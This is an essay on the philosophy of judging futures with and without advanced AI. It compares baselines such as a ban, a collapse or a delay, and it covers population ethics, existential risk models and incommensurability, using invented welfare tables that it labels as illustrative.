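# Judging a future shaped by advanced AI against a future without it: baselines, status quo bias and population ethics

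## The question and an example with five futures

Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced AI will make the future better or worse. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as humans, and so could transform society. Any answer compares a future with such AI to a future without it, so it needs a picture of each and a standard for judging which is better. Writers on AI have described the first future at length but have said much less about the second, the no-AI baseline. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether it will make the future better, because they assume different baselines.

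### Russian roulette or surgery

Critics often compare building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, with Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, the lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2023) argue that nobody could control an AI that could improve its own abilities, because people would have to explain, predict and verify the choices of something much cleverer than they are. They write that even a "safer" AI would mean playing roulette with humanity, with "a live round in almost every chamber". They want a pause and see no hurry to build superintelligence. In February 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth (Bove, 2026, *Big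 Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says he thinks the comparison is misplaced. He prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and powerful technologies other than AI look set to raise the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom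 replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

A Russian roulette player who puts the revolver down walks away healthy, and one who fires and survives is about where he started. If developing superintelligence is like that, Hunt and Yampolskiy are plainly right that there is no hurry. A heart patient who refuses surgery will soon die, and successful surgery would add years that the patient could not otherwise have. Each comparison therefore assumes a baseline and a gain from success before anyone has estimated the odds. The odds alone may not settle the question either. In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive now as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent, and a risk just under that limit is worse than firing a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded.

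The surgery comparison fits the people alive now, but not humanity as a whole. A patient is one person, who both bears the risk and enjoys the gain. Without AI, everyone alive today will die, but other people will be born, perhaps for a very long time to come. Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He examines timing only from the perspective of people alive now and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the disclaimer too convenient. He objects to the focus on people alive today, because he also cares about later generations, and he objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's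 population should agree before anyone takes so momentous a step.

Expert surveys have the same problem with the baseline. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey, has respondents rate the overall impact of superintelligence on humanity in the long run, on a scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", with "more or less neutral" in the middle. An impact is a difference from some baseline, so if one respondent expects steady progress without AI and another expects a nuclear war without it, they will put "neutral" in different places even if they foresee exactly the same future with AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also asked how good or bad the overall impact would be for humanity in the long run, and found that 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This is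 useful evidence of what researchers expect from AI, but weaker evidence on whether they expect AI to improve matters, because it does not show what each of them took the alternative to be. A narrower question helps somewhat. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists in spring 2026 assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which at least settles the place and the period.

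### Terms of the comparison

Haggstrom's complaint about later generations concerns how good the outcomes are, while his complaint about consent concerns what anyone may do to bring an outcome about. Philosophers separate these questions, and call a theory of which outcomes are better than which an axiology. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient may leave him better off and still have wronged him. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) assumes that an axiology has some bearing on what people ought to do, but leaves open whether anything else does. Someone could thus rank a future with AI above a future without it and still agree with Russell that no private company has the right to take the gamble. Comparing futures is a matter of axiology, and questions of consent, duty and rights come afterwards.

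Mogensen also asks for a ranking from no particular individual's point of view. "Better" then means simply better, not better for the old, for Americans, or for whoever owns the machines.

Most axiologies give a large role to welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A life has positive welfare, and is worth living, if the good in it outweighs the bad for that individual. It has negative welfare if the bad outweighs the good, and zero welfare if the two balance. A convenient unit is the good life-year, the welfare that a person gets from one year of good human life. Someone with 40 good life-years ahead might have 40 good years, or 80 years half as good. A life with a welfare of −50 is as bad for the one who lives it as 50 good years would be good.

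Digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware, may have welfare of their own, as humans do. Mogensen describes one kind, the emulated mind, which engineers would derive from a scan of a human and which could keep a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Others might be products of software engineering and resemble no animal that has ever lived. Copying digital minds could be cheap and reliable, so there could be a great many of them. Some writers therefore expect them to make an enormous difference to the value of the future, for better or worse, while others dismiss this as too speculative.

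An AI could do all the intellectual work in the world and have no welfare at all. Many philosophers hold that a being matters morally in its own right if and only if it is sentient, that is, capable of conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that consciousness without such feelings is enough, or that preferences are enough even without consciousness. Definitions of advanced AI concern only performance. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The exceptions are tasks with no clear measure of success and tasks, such as noughts and crosses, that humans already do about as well as possible. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian article on a survey of AI researchers, reports that the survey defined high-level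 machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The wording of such definitions affects forecasts a good deal. Researchers in that survey gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The wording matters much less for ranking outcomes, and Bostrom declines to define his terms precisely for a similar reason.

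Existing people are those alive now, whatever anyone decides about AI, while possible people may or may not come to exist, depending on what happens. In the example that follows, all digital minds count as merely possible. Bostrom calls a standard person-affecting if it counts only the interests of existing people, and impersonal if it includes all possible future generations. There are also wider person-affecting views, but he uses the narrow one.

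### Five invented futures

The example below is invented and is not a forecast. Each future starts with 8 billion people. The figures give remaining welfare per individual, in good life-years.

| Future | 8 billion existing people | Later humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 40 each | 1 trillion at 70 each | none |
| Shared | 1,400 each | 1 trillion at 200 each | 10¹⁵ at 10 each |
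| Replacement | 5 each | none | 10¹⁵ at 10 each |
| Mixed | 5 each | none | 9 × 10¹⁴ at 10 each, 10¹⁴ at −50 each |
| Empty | 5 each | none | none |

In the no-AI future, people live out lives much like today's, and a trillion others follow them. In the shared future, humans and digital minds both flourish. In the replacement future, everyone alive now dies early, no more humans are born, and a thousand trillion digital minds lead modest lives that are worth living. The mixed future is the same as the replacement future, except that a tenth of the digital minds have lives much worse than nothing. In the empty future, everyone dies early and nobody comes after.

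Two of the numbers, 40 and 1,400, come from Bostrom. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference to 40. He also supposes that medicine under superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). The example counts each of those years as one good life-year, which overstates their value if a person's thousandth year adds less to her life than her fiftieth. The other figures are made up, chosen to be easy to multiply and to separate considerations that usually occur together.

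In the table, existing people clearly do best in the shared future. They get 1,400 good life-years each, 35 times the 40 they get without AI, and only 5 in each of the other three futures. If the replacement future came about instead of the no-AI future, each would lose seven-eighths of their future welfare.

The sums over everybody are quite different. The no-AI future contains 8 billion × 40 plus 1 trillion × 70, or about 70 trillion good life-years, and existing people account for less than half of one percent of that. The replacement future contains 8 billion × 5 plus 10¹⁵ × 10, or about 10,000 trillion, roughly 140 times as much. Each digital mind in it has a seventh of the welfare of a later human in the no-AI future, but there are a thousand times as many digital minds as later humans. Theories of population ethics disagree about whether a larger sum makes a future better.

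The survey that Portfolio describes shows how easy this difference is to overlook. Its best-known question was about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer in December 2024 was 10 percent. Both the replacement future, with a thousand trillion lives worth living, and the empty future, with none, would count towards that figure.

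The example leaves a great deal out. Each row describes what happens for certain, although the roulette and surgery stories are both about risk. No row has AI taking control while most humans live on, which Bostrom thinks quite possible. The example also omits animals, which, as Mogensen points out, have always been the vast majority of the individuals that matter morally. Animals could well outlast us in the empty future, since an engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to wipe out species only distantly related to us. Past lives are left out too, because all five futures share the same past. Mogensen likewise compares worlds that differ only from now on, without asking whether history as a whole has been worth it.

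The figures also cover only welfare. Some philosophers value conserving good things that already exist, including humanity, and Haggstrom insists that people have preferences about the future that go well beyond their own well-being. In the table, a good life-year counts the same whether a human or a digital mind has it. Many philosophers would object because they think some beings have a higher moral status than others.

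Even with these simplifications, judging the futures in the table requires answering two questions. The first is which no-AI future to use as the baseline. The top row assumes a trillion later humans, which is a guess. If humanity died out soon after the people now alive, the total for that row would fall from about 70 trillion good life-years to 320 billion, while the 40 for each existing person would stay the same. The second question is whether to count only the welfare of the 8 billion people who already exist, or also that of later humans and digital minds who will exist in only some of these futures. These questions are separate, so Haggstrom could agree with Bostrom that the baseline is unsafe and still refuse to judge the outcome by the first column alone.

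## What a future without AI would be

The no-AI row of the table contains a trillion later humans, but it doesn't specify why nobody builds advanced AI or what else happens over those generations. With a steady population of 8 billion and a life expectancy of 73 years, about 110 million people are born each year, so a trillion births take roughly 9,100 years. Few people who say the world would be better off without AI are thinking of a period that long.

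### Four baselines

Some people who talk about a future without AI mean the present continued unchanged, with today's medicine, jobs and politics. Others mean the most likely future if nobody ever built advanced AI, including whatever wars, cures and epidemics came along. Many people who want AI companies to stop are comparing the current rush with a future in which somebody builds advanced AI later and more carefully. People who think humanity can flourish without advanced AI usually describe the best feasible future without it, which may be far from the most likely one.

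The unchanged present is the easiest of these to imagine, but it will not happen. Populations will age, the climate will warm and laboratories will find new drugs whatever anyone decides about AI. People may also favour the present simply because it is what they have, which would be status quo bias.

The table below compares the replacement future with one version of each baseline. In the replacement future, existing people get 5 good life-years each, and the total for everyone is about 10,000 trillion. The unchanged present has the same figures as the no-AI row, and the figures for the other baselines are invented.

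| Baseline | Each existing person gets | Sum over everyone | Replacement future, for each existing person | Replacement future, by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present continued unchanged | 40 | 70 trillion | loss of 35 | gain of 9,930 trillion |
| Likeliest no-AI future, supposing an early war kills everyone | 1 | 8 billion | gain of 4 | gain of 10,000 trillion |
| Shared future, but reached after everyone now alive has died | 40 | 10,200 trillion | loss of 35 | loss of 200 trillion |
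| Best feasible no-AI future, with 10 trillion later humans at 100 each | 100 | 1,000 trillion | loss of 95 | gain of 9,000 trillion |

Although the replacement future is the same in every row, it is worse for existing people than three of the baselines and better for them than the early war, because they would die in five years instead of one. By total welfare, it is better than three baselines and worse than a shared future that comes later.

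Bostrom's limit of 97 percent also depends on the baseline, because he weighs a chance of living 1,400 more years with superintelligence against an expected 40 more years without it. If people could expect 100 more years without it, the limit would be 93 percent.

### Three ways of never building it

"If AI were never developed" could describe at least three different worlds. In one, governments ban AI everywhere; in another, it proves technically impossible; in a third, civilisation collapses before anyone develops it.

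A lasting ban on advanced AI could also change the world in other ways. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, argues that any country that broke a global ban could become immensely rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to close down tax havens, where the gain from defecting is much smaller. The ban would also get harder to enforce every year. The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Better algorithms, which a few people with modest equipment can invent, would cut the cost further. Barnett concludes, with some hesitation, that preventing advanced AI for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, and that the distrust it created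 could outlive the ban.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is more hopeful about enforcement. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he thinks governments could cap the computing power that goes into AI by controlling the supply chain, as they do with nuclear materials. But he agrees with Barnett that enforcement would get harder over time, because hardware will get cheaper and algorithms will improve. For the first decade or two, a world with a ban could look much like ours with inspectors in the data centres, but nobody knows what it would look like after that.

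If advanced AI were technically impossible, nobody would need inspectors to prevent it. But Barnett points out that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, which suggests that a cheap machine with human intelligence is physically possible. Such machines would be impossible only if brains did something that engineers could never reproduce, and that might rule out emulated minds as well.

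In a world where civilization has collapsed, nobody builds advanced AI because nobody can keep a chip factory running. The shared future looks very good compared with that world, but much of the difference comes from having a working electricity grid rather than from having AI.

In the running example, technical impossibility could leave existing people with their 40 good life-years each. Under a police state they might live just as long but enjoy it much less, and collapse could cut the figure to 5 or 10. Neither a ban nor a technical barrier would remove the AI that people already use, so a no-AI baseline is really a baseline without *advanced* AI, and it may include a lot of less advanced AI. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation, now several years old, were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

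### The pedestrian and the bus

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to say why death is bad for the person who dies. Mogensen reports that, on the most widely accepted view, death at a given time harms someone to the extent that her life would have been better had she not died then. The counterfactual comparative account of harm extends this view to any event. It defines the harm as the welfare the person would have had without the event minus the welfare she actually has, so a negative result is a benefit. If existing people each get 5 good life-years in the replacement future and would otherwise have had 40, the harm to each of them is 40 − 5 = 35.

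The comparison depends on what we assume would otherwise have happened. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a young woman who steps off the kerb into the path of a bus and dies. To work out how her life would have gone if she hadn't died, he proposes that we remove the collision altogether, while keeping as much as possible of her life up to that moment. She then crosses the road and has decades ahead of her. If we instead changed history as little as possible, the bus would still hit her, but she would survive with terrible injuries and die a few weeks later. Her death would then have deprived her of only a few bad weeks, which can't be right.

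Mogensen applies this to human extinction. To judge how bad extinction would be, he says, we should mentally remove its cause as completely as we can and hold the rest of history fixed. This is his reply to the argument that extinction is never a great tragedy because, in the nearest alternative history, the same cause kills everyone slightly later. Removing the cause also removes the disasters it might have brought about without killing everybody, such as a war that leaves a few survivors.

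McMahan's method partly settles what a future without AI would be. Suppose advanced AI kills everyone. To measure the harm, we should imagine a future without the fatal system or the near misses and partial disasters that the same technology would have produced. But the method doesn't justify removing nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, since they did not cause the deaths. If the victims would otherwise have died in a pandemic soon afterwards, the baseline should include those deaths.

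The choice of baseline matters most when several companies are racing. Suppose one company builds a system that kills everyone, and a rival would have done the same a month later. On the simplest counterfactual account, the first company has harmed each of us only by taking away a month of life. Comparing the outcome with a future without the race gives a more sensible answer about the harm the race does, but a single company can't remove the race by dropping out. Dario Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on behalf of Anthropic, the AI company he runs. He writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the second case, the company's baseline is a future with somebody else's AI.

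Sometimes we can't remove a cause without changing too much of the past. If a woman dies after an illness that made her miserable for twenty years, for example, we can't take away the illness and keep her past. Mogensen sees a possible parallel in climate change. Existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure already commits the world to more than 1.5 degrees of warming, so a baseline without any warming would rewrite too much history. AI now looks similar. Companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it when Aguirre wrote in early 2025, and anyone who describes a world without it has to choose when that world's history diverges from ours. That date determines whether the baseline includes today's chatbots, which it would if the histories diverged now but not if they diverged in 2015.

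### Stagnation or a good life without AGI

People disagree most about the most likely future without advanced AI. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, an online essay, quotes one pessimist who expects the future to be "short and grim" if AI never arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what this report calls advanced AI. The pessimist thinks we will most likely kill ourselves with synthetic biology, and that if we don't, a mixture of economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates will make the world poorer and its institutions worse.

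Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, worry more about limits on what humanity could ever achieve. They think curing ageing, protecting the planet from every natural disaster and settling other star systems are too hard for people without advanced AI. On this view, humanity would stay on Earth, living about as well as it does now, until it went extinct. The size of that loss depends partly on population ethics, because most of what would be missing is the welfare of people who would never exist.

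The fear of synthetic biology is partly in tension with the fear of stagnation. Synthetic biology is dangerous because biology keeps advancing, so fewer new weapons would appear if science stalled. A pessimist who expects both has to believe that laboratories can already make something capable of ending civilisation, or will be able to before progress stops. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

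In response to pessimists, *Concrete positive visions* lists what a future without advanced AI could include, such as cheap solar and nuclear power, life extension, genetic engineering to wipe out malaria, new cities with their own rules, taxes on land value and markets that forecast whether a drug will work. Progress in one area would make progress in others easier. The essay states that none of this shows such a world to be likely. One reader objected that collapsing birth rates and biological risks would probably be fatal to a world without advanced AI. Another complained that drugs against ageing take decades to test, since researchers must wait to see how long people live, whereas AI could predict the effects. A reply in the comments suggested that a distant successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might do this without being AGI.

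Aguirre turns that reply into a policy proposal. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and allow "Tool AI", which lacks that combination. He notes that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He believes such tools could give people almost everything they want from AGI, though he admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. It is less certain that the tools would remain Tool AI, because he warns that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the other two.

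I don't think the positive visions refute the grim forecast, or the other way round, because they concern different baselines, and a good future without advanced AI could well be possible but improbable. A list of good things that people could achieve is evidence about the best feasible future. The pessimists are describing the most likely future, and their evidence is a set of worrying trends, most of which have so far coincided with continued growth.

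### How long such a world would last

Existential risk is the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing this risk is less valuable if it is high in every century. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's simple numerical model of the risk.

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives has the same value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further full centuries:

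(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is 999 centuries.

The no-AI row assumes a trillion later humans, which would take about 91 centuries and implies a constant risk of about 1.1 percent per century. At 20 percent per century, the four expected centuries would hold about 44 billion later humans with 3 trillion good life-years in total, less than a twentieth of what the row assumes. For people alive now, a 20 percent risk spread evenly over the century would lower their 40 good life-years to about 38. A high background risk therefore makes the no-AI baseline much worse for anyone who counts later generations, but only slightly worse for anyone who counts only existing people.

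Some estimates are that high. Thorstad cites Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by the same date. But these figures cover all causes, and Thorstad adds that people who think the risk is high attribute most of it to dangers such as rogue AI and bioterrorism. Anyone applying the figures to a world without AI has to subtract AI's share first. If half of a 20 percent risk came from AI, the remaining 10 percent would give 0.9/0.1 = 9 centuries instead of 4. Someone who cites the full 20 percent to show that we need AI to save us is including risk that a world without AI wouldn't face.

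The risk might also fall. Many people who think it is high now believe we live in a "time of perils", which will end once humanity learns to handle its new powers. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, the expected future is about 641 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the expected future is about 111 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the figure is back to about 4, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

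Thorstad doubts that the drop in risk will come. He thinks one of the best arguments for it is an economic one from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come more from technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Safety is also a global public good, so each country would rather let the others pay for it.

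He sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. Those who expect a short and grim future without AI have to assume something like this. The no-AI baseline is a few centuries long if only advanced AI can reduce the risk, but it could last for tens of thousands of years if ordinary politics can do so fairly soon. The same AI future would then compare much less favourably with the baseline.

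### Later rather than never

Much of the argument about AI is not about a future that never has it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to building them before anyone knows how to make them safe, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. For people dying today, they recommend faster medical research, specialised AI and brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine can revive people whose brains were preserved. Nobody has yet revived anyone this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think revival might not need superhuman AI, but if it does, brain preservation helps only if someone eventually builds such AI.

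Amodei wants a much shorter delay. In September 2026 he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to halt training. He thought "an extra year or two" before the models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve its successors.

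In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) thinks this falls far short. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. He thinks developers should wait to build dangerous systems until they know with high confidence how to build them safely. He and Amodei disagree about whether to delay advanced AI by months or years, but both include it in their baseline.

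Aguirre argues that if people wait until they can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but if they rush, they may lose everything. "Almost everyone" is fair for a delay of a year or two. But some 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), and after a century's delay nearly everyone now alive would have died without those benefits. Finding the delay that would be best for existing people requires a separate calculation.

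A delay can also become permanent. Barnett recalls that in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. He expects something similar with AI if developers have to prove that their systems are safe, because nobody knows how to do that. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

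Even a small chance that the delay becomes permanent can change the comparison. By the sum of welfare, the replacement future was 200 trillion good life-years worse than a shared future reached later. But if waiting has more than about a 2 percent chance of leading to the no-AI future instead, its expected sum falls below the replacement future's 10,000 trillion. Many people will see that result as a reason to distrust the sum. It also shows why someone who argues for waiting needs to address what happens if the delay is permanent.

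### When the baseline matters

An axiology that can compare every pair of futures gives a complete ranking without a baseline. For existing people, the shared future is better than the no-AI future, which is better than the replacement future, and this order stays the same whichever one we treat as the baseline. A government that had such a ranking and knew for certain what each of its options would lead to could choose the best one without deciding whether AI was a gain or a loss.

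Words such as "harm", "benefit" and "loss" do need a baseline, and so do complaints. Suppose a company's AI brings about the replacement future, and someone with five years left complains that it has taken 35 good life-years from her. The company replies that a war would have killed her within a year, so it has given her four. They can agree on how good each future is for her and still disagree about whether the company harmed or benefited her. To settle that, they would have to agree on what would have happened without the company's AI, and on whether that is the right comparison when a rival was about to build the same thing.

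The distinction is less clear for people who think that harms and complaints help decide which outcome is better, as some person-affecting views hold. They have to choose a baseline before they can rank the futures.

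## Whether such different futures can be ranked, and by whose values

Someone could object that nobody could rank the no-AI future and the shared future, even if they knew every figure in the table. The two futures contain different kinds of mind, different goods and different ways of life. No common measure covers all of these, and without one there is no fact about which future is better. If so, the question of whether AI will make the future better has no answer, and better forecasts wouldn't provide one.

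These two futures are easy to compare on welfare alone, because humans do far better in the shared one and its digital minds have lives worth living. The comparison becomes hard for people who also value things that are not in the table. Suppose humans in the no-AI future govern themselves, make their own discoveries and do work that somebody needs, while AIs do almost all of this in the shared future. A person who cares about self-government as well as welfare might study both futures and find neither better.

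### Different kinds and no common measure

People often compare things that differ in kind, as these futures do. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and finds no obvious answer. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor she invents. Both comparisons are between a composer and a sculptor, so the difference between music and sculpture can't be what makes the first one hard. Likewise, the no-AI future is plainly better than one in which everybody dies early and a single digital mind has a few pleasant hours.

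Chang also holds that if one thing is better than another, it must be better in some respect. That respect can simply be a list of everything relevant. Someone comparing careers might list salary, interest and free time. For futures, the list might include welfare, self-government and knowledge. Two people who disagree about AI may be using different lists. If so, they should argue about what belongs on the list before the ranking.

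The claim about a common measure is harder to assess because it is ambiguous. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used "incommensurable", which literally means lacking a common measure, for a jumble of loosely related ideas. Some of these ideas are compatible with a clear ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. If human self-government trumped the welfare of digital minds, there would be no rate of exchange between them, but the no-AI future would still be better than the replacement future, however many happy digital minds the latter contained. Griffin also describes a weaker relation, discontinuity, in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount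 of another.

So the lack of a common unit doesn't show that two futures can't be ranked. One would have to show that neither is better and that they aren't equally good.

### One more good year for everyone

The small-improvement argument tries to show that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Chang traces it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with a choice between careers in corporate law and philosophy. Suppose neither career seems better than the other. If the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary, the legal career improves, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two had been equal, any improvement in one would have made it better than the other, so they weren't equal.

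If every human in the no-AI future had one more good life-year, existing people would have 41 instead of 40, later humans would have 71 instead of 70, and the sum would rise by about a trillion. This would clearly be better than the original no-AI future. But somebody torn between self-government and the long lives of the shared future would probably still be torn. If so, the original futures weren't equally good, and if neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

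Chang argues that we can fail to rank two things even when we aren't missing some fact about which is better or whether they are equal. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and neither tastes better to you, it's odd to insist that one does without your knowing it. Similarly, a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has more talent has positive grounds for its verdict and doesn't merely lack evidence that one does. These examples don't help much with AI, because nobody has tried the shared future or studied a civilisation of digital minds.

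Chang has a more abstract version of the argument that doesn't rely on a verdict about any particular pair. It assumes that one extra good day per person could never lift the no-AI future from worse than the shared future to better. A no-AI future full of wretched lives is worse than the shared future. If it is improved by one good day per person at a time until it is better, at some point it must be neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good at that point, because then half a day more would make it better and half a day less would make it worse. Those two versions are only one day apart, so the assumption rules this out.

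This version is stronger, but it still depends on the claim about the extra day. People who think that only total welfare matters will reject that claim, because they think there is an exact point at which one future becomes better than the other. The argument works only for people who accept several values and think there is no exact way to weigh them against each other.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

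If neither future is better and they aren't equally good, many philosophers conclude that they are incomparable. Chang thinks this doesn't follow, because there may be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom is more creative, though they aren't equally creative. She imagines making Michelangelo slightly less creative in a single respect, again and again, until he is as bad as Talentlessi, a bad artist who is comparable with Mozart. If one small change of this kind can't make comparable things incomparable, we can work back up the sequence and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too, so they must be on a par.

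*Parity and Comparability* raises an objection to the step from small changes to comparability. Chang herself says the step fails when we compare outcomes by a strict rule instead of weighing considerations against each other. Under one such rule, an outcome is better only if it's better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people have welfare of 10 and 9 in one outcome and 9 and 10 in the other, the rule can't rank the outcomes. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes that outcome better than the first, so a small change has made them comparable.

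Some people accept that rule because they think nobody can weigh one person's good against another's. John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, finds this implausible. Suppose some good luck could go either to someone who would hardly notice it or to someone it would lift out of severe poverty. Broome argues that anyone who believes in overall goodness at all must agree that it would be better if the poor person got it. Once we accept that weighing is sometimes possible, we should expect cases where the right weights are unclear.

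Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. We can compare a fixed no-AI future with a range of shared futures that differ only in welfare, from splendid lives to barely tolerable ones. If the best are better than the no-AI future and the worst are worse, there may be some in between for which, on Broome's view, it's neither true nor false that the shared future is better. In the same way, it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

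Broome's argument uses the collapsing principle. If it's false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. He imagines Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians, choosing between two candidates, Exe and Wye. If it's false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was, the suburb should plainly go to Exe. Now suppose there is a zone in the middle of the row where it's false that either future is better. If the zone's upper edge were blurred, it would contain shared futures for which it's false that the no-AI future is better, but not quite false that the shared future is better. By the principle, those shared futures would be better, so the edge would have to be sharp. Broome can't believe in a sharp edge that nobody could detect, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

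He admits that his own view also leaves a sharp boundary, between "true" and "not true", and calls this the lesser of two evils. The principle is controversial. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on the claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability. The philosopher Luke Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without using the principle.

These theories imply different answers to the question of whether the shared future is better than the no-AI future. If the two are incomparable or on a par, neither is better. If the comparison is vague, the question has no definite answer. The differences between them also matter for choice, because many philosophers think that nobody can justify choosing between incomparable options. Parity might allow a justified choice, although Chang leaves explaining how to later work.

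None of the theories makes every comparison hard. The empty future has no later lives and no self-government to make up for everyone's early death. Someone who can't decide between the no-AI and shared futures can still rank both above the empty one, unless she thinks the later lives would be bad enough to make extinction preferable. She can therefore object to a project likely to end in the empty future without deciding whether successful AI would be an improvement.

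### A zero and a unit for digital minds

Comparing futures by welfare is also difficult because it requires a common scale for humans and digital minds. The table gives the welfare of both in good life-years, which assumes that a score of 10 means the same for a digital mind as for a human. For that to be true, the two scales must share a zero, so that "worth living" has the same meaning for both, and a unit, so that a gain of one good life-year is equally large for both.

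When the same people exist in both futures, where we set zero doesn't affect the comparison. An existing person has 1,360 more good life-years in the shared future than in the no-AI future. Setting zero 20 points too high or too low would change both figures equally, so the difference would still be 1,360. But the digital minds exist in only one of the futures, so an error about their zero doesn't cancel out. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that ranking populations of different sizes takes stronger assumptions about how welfare compares than ranking outcomes for a fixed population.

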